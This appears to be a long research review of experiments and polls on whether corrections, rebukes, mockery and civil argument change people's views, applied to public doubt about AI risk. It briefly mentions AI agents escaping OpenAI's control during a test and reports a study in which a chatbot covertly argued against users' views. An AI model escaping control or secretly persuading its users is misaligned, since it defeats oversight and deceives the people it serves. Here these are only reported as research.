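Over the next 24 hours, the people who had been corrected retweeted news sources of about 1% lower quality, their retweets leaned just over 1% further toward one party, and the language in those retweets was about 3% more toxic, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* (2021). The tweets they wrote themselves didn't get worse.

Rand, one of the researchers, thinks this is because people write tweets with some care but retweet quickly. In his view, a public correction makes people think about things like embarrassment instead of accuracy. The effect was slightly larger when the correction seemed to come from someone in their own party, so dislike of the other side probably doesn't explain it.

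The researchers measured what people shared next, not whether they still believed the false story, so the result doesn't count as a backfire effect. The changes were also small, but they followed a polite correction, and MIT News notes that a more argumentative one might have worse effects.

A much larger study followed people for longer. On X (formerly Twitter), users can propose a note correcting a misleading post, and the note appears publicly if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. For comparison, they used similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

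After their first public correction, people wrote about as many posts as the comparison group (an estimated change of −0.1%, with a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points). They also didn't write detectably fewer misleading posts. But the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand wrote 10.2% more posts after the correction. These accounts also seem to have written about 8% more misleading posts, though that result is less certain because Chuai and colleagues tested several outcomes.

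Nobody randomly assigned the notes, so the corrected accounts may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. If the increase is real, either defiance or a wish to answer critics could explain it. Like Pinker's long answer to Alexander, the extra writing doesn't show stronger belief.

Chuai and colleagues also checked whether other users' replies became more outraged around the time the note appeared. The amount people posted changed by about the same amount whether or not they faced growing outrage. This suggests that an angry audience adds little to the effect of a correction, but the evidence is weak because angry replies also depend on what the person posted.

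### Rebuking people who post racist abuse

Other researchers have approached people who broke a social norm rather than got a fact wrong. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 white men who had used a racist slur against Black people while harassing others on Twitter. He randomly chose some to rebuke from an account he controlled and left the rest alone. In the rebuke, quoted in VICE's *Twitter Bots Can Fight Racism If They’re White and Popular*, he reminded them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language.

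The rebuke was always worded the same way, but the account that sent it had either a white or a Black cartoon face, and either about 500 followers or almost none. Across two months of data, only the white account with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur. VICE reports that men rebuked by the Black account with two followers used more racist language afterward.

This fits the research on criticism from insiders and outsiders. But with about 50 men in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, and the results for particular accounts could easily include a fluke. Some men also tweeted too little afterward for Munger to measure a change, and he counted them as having stopped using the slur. When he assumed instead that they hadn't changed, the effects were slightly smaller.

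In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, Munger rebuked people who were insulting their political opponents on Twitter. He reports in *Don't @ Me* (2020) that rebukes containing a moral appeal reduced incivility over the next week more than rebukes without one. There was no clear effect on the first day, so a study as short as the one on false political stories would have missed it. The result supports mild moral criticism, at least when the aim is to get people to behave better.

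Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared different kinds of reply. They identified 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages and randomly assigned them to no reply or one of three replies:

- **Empathy.** The reply said, for example, that such language really hurts African Americans.
- **Warning.** It reminded the writer that friends and family could see the tweet.
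- **Humor.** It showed a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

People who got the empathic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet (0.21 SD). Over the next four weeks, they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average (0.10 SD). The warning and the joke had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The animal picture was the closest thing to ridicule in these experiments, and it had no detectable effect. But it was mild, and it gave people no reason to change their minds, unlike the Hungarian recording that combined jokes with arguments. The evidence for empathy is also weaker than it looks. Even the effect on deletion narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing several outcomes. Hangartner and colleagues also found that people who got the empathic reply sent about 92 fewer tweets in total, while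 the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't clearly fall. Some of them may just have used Twitter less, which would still spare the people they would have abused but wouldn't show that anyone had been persuaded.

In a follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (2025), Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues replied to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies only expressed disapproval. Others asked senders to consider the perspective of the people they had insulted, for instance by remembering a time when they were attacked online themselves.

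| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective of the people insulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes the tweet received | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Only the rise in deletions from 5.1% to 8.7% is clearly reliable. Disapproval did not backfire, and the experiment can't show that disapproval worked less well than asking people to take another perspective. Likes fell partly because nobody can like a deleted tweet, though bystanders may also have seen the reply and thought less of the tweet.

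The senders wrote 418 replies. In 13 they apologized, in 180 they repeated the abuse or attacked the account that had criticized them, and the rest were neutral. Gennaro and colleagues found no sign that any one kind of message drew more attacks. The criticism made people more likely to delete their tweets, so the replies were a poor guide to its effect. An advocate likewise can't tell from a few furious answers how everyone else reacted.

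Threats can work too, if the speaker can carry them out. *Short of Suspension* reports that warning Twitter users that they might lose their accounts reduced their hateful language for a week, and that the warnings that seemed most legitimate worked best. Someone who fears losing an account has a reason to post differently even if their beliefs stay the same. AI-safety advocates have no comparable power over skeptics.

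Results about racist abuse apply only partly to doubt about AI risk. Most people who use a slur know that others consider it wrong, so a rebuke can remind them of that rule. There is no such rule against thinking that AI is safe. The experiments are more relevant to getting people on either side of the AI dispute to stop abusing each other. If Munger's result applies there, a well-known AI-safety advocate is more likely than Pinker to persuade other advocates to stop mocking skeptics.

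### Sarcasm in ordinary arguments

Sarcasm looks more useful in an observational study. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) analyzed 130,127 conversations on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, when Germans were arguing fiercely about refugees. They used software to sort 1.15 million tweets by style, then looked at what people wrote next.

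Simple opinions without insults did best. People wrote fewer hateful tweets after them, whether the researchers looked at the next tweet, the rest of the conversation or the whole day. Within conversations, sarcasm was also followed by less hate, especially when organized political groups were taking part. Toxicity fell after constructive comments, such as facts and honest questions, but people's language became more like that of the organized groups.

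However, people choose when to be sarcastic, and they may save it for arguments that would have calmed down anyway because the angriest users were already losing interest. Lasser and colleagues compared similar tweets, users and conversations to reduce this problem, but they could match only on what they could measure. Hateful users may also have left after someone mocked them, which would make the remaining tweets milder even if nobody had changed. And people who become less hateful haven't necessarily come to agree with whoever was sarcastic.

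The researchers left insults out of their statistical models because insults so often appeared alongside hostile statements about other groups, so the study doesn't estimate the effect of insults.

Similar problems would affect a study of insults on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. If polite replies changed more minds there, that might be because polite people argue better, or because people who are ready to reconsider attract politer replies. Moderators also remove rude comments, and the people who post there have asked others to change their minds, which few AI-risk skeptics have done.

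### Long conversations with voters

Canvassers have had some of the most lasting success at persuading people outside the laboratory. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, report three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

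In one experiment, canvassers who only made arguments had no detectable effect. Those who made the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without passing judgment, reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 SD, and the change lasted at least four months. The effect is small, but in most of the experiments on ridicule and insults, researchers didn't test whether effects lasted even a day.

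In a news explainer excerpted on downes.ca, Broockman contrasts these conversations with the way Twitter users condemn people they disagree with, and credits the conversations' success to "doing the exact opposite". The experiments support him only in part. They show that argument is more persuasive when canvassers also exchange stories without judgment. They don't show how much less persuasive a contemptuous canvasser would be, because the canvassers who didn't exchange stories weren't told to condemn anyone.

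*Listen for a Change?* (Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat, 2025), a longitudinal experiment, varied separately whether the persuader told a story and whether they listened attentively. The story changed people's attitudes, and the change was still there weeks later. Attentive listening made people think better of the persuader but didn't make them more persuaded, so being listened to may not be why the voters changed their minds.

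Both results can be true because a canvasser can do any of these things without the others:

- **Avoid contempt.** A canvasser can be perfectly respectful while reading out a list of statistics.
- **Exchange stories.** A canvasser can describe an immigrant friend's experience and pay little attention to the answer.
- **Listen well.** A canvasser can ask thoughtful questions for ten minutes and never give the voter a reason to change.

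The 2020 experiments tested a non-judgmental exchange of stories without separating its parts. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested different uses of stories separately and found the best support for letting people hear about the experience of someone in the group they were prejudiced against. This suggests that the story contributed more to the effect than the listening did. None of these experiments tested contempt on its own.

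Listening therefore had much the same effect as politeness did in Yuan's blog posts. It could still help in other ways, such as getting a skeptic to agree to a second conversation. By listening, the advocate also learns which objections to answer.

Stories may help less with AI risk than with prejudice. An immigrant's account of being afraid of deportation bears directly on how a voter feels about immigrants. An engineer's account of losing sleep over AI shows that the engineer is sincere, but a skeptic already knows that some engineers are worried and thinks they are wrong. When people argued with AI about conspiracy theories, evidence persuaded them far more than sympathy did. An advocate might do better with a story that contains evidence, such as how AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during a test.

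### A chatbot that asks people about their abuse

Chatbots have changed people's beliefs in surveys. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could also change the behavior of unpaid participants. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited people to talk to a chatbot if moderators had removed one of their comments and software had rated the same comment as toxic. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people accepted, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation.

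At first, the chatbot asked people why they had written the comment. Many defended themselves, and several found the chatbot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" So for a second wave of participants, the researchers gave it a more casual tone and had it ask broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. They also stopped mentioning the removed comment in the invitation.

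| | Direct approach | Softer approach |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility from the user | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations in which the user reflected on their behavior | 12% | 34% |

The softer approach led to much better conversations, but fewer than half as many people agreed to have one. If the researchers had sent 1,000 invitations of each kind and everyone who accepted had talked to the chatbot, the direct approach would have produced about 198 conversations, 24 of them reflective and 58 hostile. The softer approach would have produced about 92, with 31 reflective and 10 hostile. Per invitation, the softer approach loses most of its advantage in reflection but still provokes far less hostility.

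The two groups differed in more than the chatbot's tone. People who accepted the vaguer invitation may have been calmer to begin with, and the researchers approached the two groups in different months. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the hostility was due to condescension.

Neither approach changed people's behavior. Over the four weeks after moderators removed the comment, people who had talked to the chatbot posted about as much toxic material as the control group, and about as many of them had further comments removed. People who had reflected on their behavior didn't improve more than the others. Foote and colleagues suggest that some of them rarely posted abuse anyway, which would leave little to improve. People who had posted more toxic material beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

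The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models, which are much stronger, might do better. Changing a habit is also harder than changing an answer on a survey. But the result is a reason not to judge a method by how well the conversation seems to go, since a skeptic may thank an advocate for a thoughtful discussion and go on thinking and writing as before.

### How much effects shrink outside surveys

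Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared persuasion in ordinary life with persuasion in a survey, using the same people. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions of the chatbot for another eight weeks.

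Some people used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of those people also had a single conversation in a survey with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

The single open conversation moved people's attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034 SD). When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about 1.

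One reason is that people seldom heard the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. That was after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Being assigned to the covert version raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, then

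average effect = increase in the share reached × effect on those reached,

or 0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068. So even people who heard the argument moved by only about 0.07 SD, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Failing to reach people halved the effect, and something else cut it by another factor of five.

For one thing, the covert arguments were much shorter. In a typical conversation where the subject came up, the chatbot wrote 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People may also have forgotten a remark they had read weeks earlier, whereas those in the survey answered immediately after the conversation. Consistent with this, attitudes had moved more among people who had an opening to discuss the subject in the day before the final survey, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the timing.

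This wasn't a test of tone, and it doesn't mean that every laboratory result shrinks by a factor of ten. Someone who chooses to read a long article about AI risk gets a full argument, as people in the survey did, while someone who sees one sentence of it in a social media feed gets something more like the covert version. The finding that AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points is therefore no reason to expect the same from occasional posts.

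Mockery may also do less harm in ordinary life, in absolute terms. In the earlier example, a civil argument raises people's estimates of AI risk by 0.3 SD and mockery halves that increase. If both effects are ten times smaller in ordinary life, the civil argument raises estimates by 0.03 SD and mockery reduces that increase by 0.015 SD. Researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 700 in the survey. A field experiment of ordinary size that found no difference would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether mockery had halved the effect.

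The proportional loss could be larger in ordinary life, because people can leave. Even the covert chatbot, which insulted nobody, made people slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD) and slightly more likely to think it was biased. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but Velez and colleagues were paying them for at least ten conversations a week.

Researchers could more easily measure how many readers leave than how many change their minds. A website could randomly show visitors a civil or a mocking version of the same article about AI risk and record how far they read and whether they come back. With 2,000 readers of each version, researchers could easily detect a drop from 60% to 55% in the share who finish. To learn whether the mocking version drives away skeptics in particular, they would also have to ask visitors for their views on AI risk before they read the article.

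## Surveys of who doubts AI risk, and whether doubt has become partisan

About a quarter of American adults say they aren't worried that AI could threaten human survival. Advocates who mock AI-risk skeptics are mocking these people, though many of them have probably not thought about the subject enough to count as skeptics. According to Kahan's theory, the mockery will do the most harm if people come to see doubt as typical of one political party. American liberals and conservatives worried about AI in nearly equal numbers in 2023, but by September 2026 they no longer did.

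### How many people doubt the danger

Pollsters get very different numbers depending on how they ask. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all.

Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still say they are "concerned" about it, because it would be so bad if it happened. A poll for Politico on September 13–15 instead asked 2,064 adults how large the risk is. Of these, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent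 (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The remaining 15% presumably gave an answer in between or weren't sure.

The share falls much further when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, and only 27% said it was. The poll came before the news of September, which may explain part of the difference. But the other 73% aren't all skeptics. Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, could honestly have told the pollster that extinction isn't likely.

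The best estimate from these polls is that 22% to 25% of American adults doubt the danger. The share who doubt it firmly may be closer to the 11% who told Quinnipiac they weren't concerned at all, but neither pollster asked people how much they had thought about it.

Many doubters want AI regulated anyway. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91% of people said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Out of every 100 adults, 25 were unconcerned about human survival and at most 9 didn't think guardrails were important, so at least 16 of the 25 wanted guardrails. By the same reasoning, at least 11 of the 25 supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, which 86% of the public favored. Pinker and Alexander's agreement on regulation is therefore fairly ordinary, and a campaigner who insults doubters insults many potential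 supporters.

Doubting the danger is also different from doubting the people who warn about it. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are trying to make their products look powerful, while about half thought the leaders meant it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must therefore distrust the companies and still worry about AI.

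### Worried people who do little about it

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not name it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters could pick only two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still put prices first. Others may feel they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried mostly about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

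These voters already believe what advocates want skeptics to believe, so ridiculing skeptics can't further persuade them of the danger. At best it might stir them to act, though in the evidence from petitions on X, outraged posts spread further but brought in no more signatures. Some of these voters may have become more engaged since the poll. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that AI gained more importance to the public in one week of September 2026 than in the whole previous year.

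### The gap between the parties

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on April 3, 2023, how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned and 40% were not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives was nearly unchanged, at 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

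A 3-point gap in one direction became a 17-point gap in the other, and liberals account for nearly all of the change. If conservatives had started to treat doubt as part of being conservative, their concern would probably have fallen, but it stayed where it was.

Group loyalty could still have had an effect. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. If this had raised concern among conservatives as much as among liberals, as Coppock's work would suggest, about 64% of conservatives would now be concerned. Something may have kept their concern from rising that much, such as the politicians and media they trust. Or liberals may have had their own reason to become more worried, such as seeing technology executives side with Donald Trump. The people in each group may also have changed, since some who called themselves liberal in 2023 no longer do.

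Polls broken down by party suggest that much of the partisan gap is recent. By March 2026, YouGov had asked about the danger that any technology, not only AI, would end the human race. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people what effect they expected AI to have (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). At the end of May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. Three September polls came out within about three weeks of one another: one by Politico, one reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and one of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders.

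| Dates (2026) | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March | YouGov | Concerned that technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| February–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effects will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| September 13–15 | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
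| September 18–21 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 24–28 | Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

The gaps were between 5 and 9 points before the summer and between 10 and 25 in September. But each row comes from a different question, so some of the increase could be due to wording. The September YouGov row includes only the strongest answer, so a Republican who thinks the risks are "somewhat serious" counts as unworried.

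The two questions about pace match most closely. The overall share hardly changed, with 65% saying "too quickly" in May and 64% saying "too fast" in September. Among Democrats the share rose by about 4 points, while among Republicans it fell by about 16. Different pollsters can disagree by several points, partly because they vary in how they reach people and how they count those who only lean toward a party, but a 16-point drop would be hard to explain that way.

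This comparison seems to contradict the trend by ideology, in which liberals moved and conservatives didn't. Both could be true if the questions measure different opinions. President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, so a loyal Republican could stop saying that AI was moving too fast without changing their mind about whether it was dangerous. The Politico poll somewhat supports this explanation. In it, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 44% wanted to pause development. Among Harris voters, the figures were 70% and 58%.

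### A gap is not yet an identity

Republicans can be less worried than Democrats on average without thinking of doubt as a Republican opinion, and the Politico figures suggest this is the case, at least for the risk of extinction. About 40% of Trump voters and 30% of Harris voters did not say there was at least a moderate risk. Since the two candidates won nearly equal shares of the vote, Trump voters made up about 57% of these doubters and Harris voters about 43%. An advocate who mocked doubters as Trump supporters would be wrong about the Harris voters and would give the Trump voters a new reason to connect doubt with their party.

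People also don't think of AI as either party's issue. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's members preferred their own party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

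In early 2026, people's expectations of AI differed more by age than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI's effects to be negative, compared with 32% of those 65 and over, a gap three times as large as the one between the parties. People who never used AI were also more negative than heavy users (46% to 34%). Clearer Thinking's analysis of data from October 2025 found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. All the personal characteristics in its model together explained only 8% of the differences between people.

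Doubt doesn't seem to depend on profession either. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about human extinction, compared with 41% of all respondents. Many people in that group have never worked on AI, though, so the result is only weak evidence about AI researchers.

### Why AI was slow to divide voters

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tried to explain why political parties had mostly ignored AI. They ran a preregistered survey experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised more jobs and policies to promote the technology.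 In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before continuing.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People mostly moved away from their prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic about jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had started out optimistic. This is the opposite of a backfire effect and fits the results of the large correction experiments. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the political left and right.

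Participants could also choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this by 3 to 3.5 points and made people who still wanted to sign more likely to pick the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party would gain little from campaigning on AI, because it wouldn't divide voters or mobilize supporters. Their paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is a little too broad, because the pessimistic statement, which was the closest to a warning, had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

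Of all participants, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one. Advocates who rely on surveys of what worried people say they will do can expect a similar gap.

We can't infer from these results how voters would respond to a fight over extinction. The statements were about jobs and the economy, and their effects on policy views had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. If Kahan is right that people divide over a risk when they learn where their own side stands, an experiment with an invented politician also leaves out much of what would divide them.

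In September 2026, Wilkins still described both parties as unwilling to exploit public mistrust of AI companies before the midterm elections (*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*), although some real leaders had taken sides by then.

### The campaign after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Landymore reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Within weeks, his posts had 173 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

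Hostility toward people who warn about AI rose at the same time. Johnston analyzed it for the newsletter Model Republic. He is an AI-safety advocate himself, so he was studying attacks on his own side. With the help of AI tools, he searched for keywords, collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included:

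- calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" (effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI);
- linking AI safety to the "woke left";
- criticizing METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do;
- arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had been around for a long time, and all nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

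Johnston traces much of the activity to overlapping groups with a stake in the outcome. They include the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which are connected to the AI industry, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who consider safety fears industry hype.

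Johnston's evidence that the attacks increased is fairly strong, but his evidence that anyone coordinated them is much weaker. When a thread gets 173 million views, people who disagree with it will post at the same time without anyone organizing them. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. He also didn't count hostile posts in the other direction. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are working to publicize AI risk too, and that they deserve skepticism.

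Only some of the nine lines are mockery. "Doomer cult" is ridicule, and "woke" is an identity threat aimed at conservatives who might worry about AI. But the claim that liability law is enough is an ordinary argument. The total number of posts therefore measures opposition to AI-safety advocates better than it measures contempt for them.

### Why the polls can't show whether the mockery worked

Someone who thinks mockery fails could point out that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival at the end of September, after three weeks of mockery. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% also expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Someone who thinks mockery works could answer that Republicans were much less likely than in May to say AI was moving too fast. Both could be right about what happened but wrong about what caused it.

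The trouble is that several things happened at once, and some of them would have pushed opinion in opposite directions:

change in the polls = effect of the news + effect of Trump's position + effect of the mockery + differences between the polls.

Pollsters observe only the total change, so they can't tell whether mockery persuaded people or backfired. Ignoring differences between the polls, two sets of invented numbers would both produce the 16-point fall among Republicans. In the first, Coxon's resignation and the other news raised the figure by 10 points, Trump's position lowered it by 16, and mockery persuaded enough people to lower it by another 10. In the second, the news had no effect, Trump's position lowered the figure by 20 points, and mockery offended enough people to raise it by 4.

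Timing can't separate these explanations either, because Trump, the industry groups and the hostile accounts all spoke up within weeks of each other, and every September poll came after the campaign had started. YouGov's trend among liberals and conservatives starts in 2023, which is too early to show how much of the gap opened in September. The polls also don't show who saw the attacks, and a Republican who has never used X may have heard Trump's opinion on the news without coming across the phrase "doomer cult".

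Even if the campaign did reduce concern among Republicans, that would be evidence about mocking people who warn about AI. Mocking skeptics might work differently, because different people would be doing the mocking and most of the public would already agree with them.

A survey that questioned the same people before and after September 8, and asked which posts they had seen, would be more informative. But people choose whom to follow, so those who saw the most ridicule of AI-safety advocates were probably following accounts that already disliked the advocates.

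## Experiments and discussions about AI risk itself

An experimenter could avoid that problem by randomly choosing who sees the mockery. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies ridicule, moral condemnation or condescension in messages about AI risk, whether the messages come from people who warn about it or people who doubt it.

In a LessWrong discussion, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, one commenter advised fellow advocates to try patience and "not ridiculing & vilifying & infantilizing those you hope to win over". *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that calling people who fear AI "doomers" turns a conclusion they drew from the evidence into part of their identity, and that people think less clearly about anything that is part of their identity. If so, calling skeptics "deniers" should have the same effect. Neither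 writer had data on how people respond to these insults.

Researchers have tested whether messages without insults change people's views of AI risk. These results show the most persuasion that could be lost by mocking skeptics instead, though mockery could also make them more skeptical.

### Short arguments for the public

The research group AI Impacts ran four small polls of Americans, with about 570 participants in total, and described them in September 2024 in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

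In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. Participants in the first poll may have lowered their estimates because they found the counterarguments more convincing than the arguments, so the decreases are not clear evidence of a backfire effect.

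One of the eleven texts was a decoy, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but arguing only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates but the third best on how compelling people found it. One participant rated a text 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Clearly some of these answers were noise, and asking people whether an argument is good is a poor way to learn whether it changed their minds.

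The argument from expert opinion did worst. One commenter suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Telling people that experts are worried may reassure those who were already more worried than the experts. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy", and the main one had about 45 people per text, so the ranking of the arguments could easily be luck.

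Two other surveys found much larger shifts. In 2023, 500 Americans and Dutch people read articles or watched videos about AI risk from outlets such as Vox and CNN. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*). In a pilot by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach about AI, 100 people each read one of four short texts, and 79% said they had become more concerned.

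Neither survey had a control group. In the first, people answered the same question shortly before and after a warning, and could guess how their answers were supposed to change. Wilson didn't ask about people's views beforehand, only how the text had affected them, and 20 of the 100 respondents were friends and family. Given how people responded to the argument about music, I expect some of them would report more concern after reading almost anything.

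### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

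Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same range.

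The audience at Soares's talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was not typical. Before he spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. The 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the talk were also a self-selected part of that audience. Another 40 answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they disliked what they heard. If nobody outside the 89 changed their mind, the average shift across the whole audience was about 3 points.

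Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some attendees may have felt they should give a higher number, even anonymously. The organizers could have surveyed a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterward. That would stop people from matching or deliberately changing their first answer, though it would not remove the pressure to agree with the speaker.

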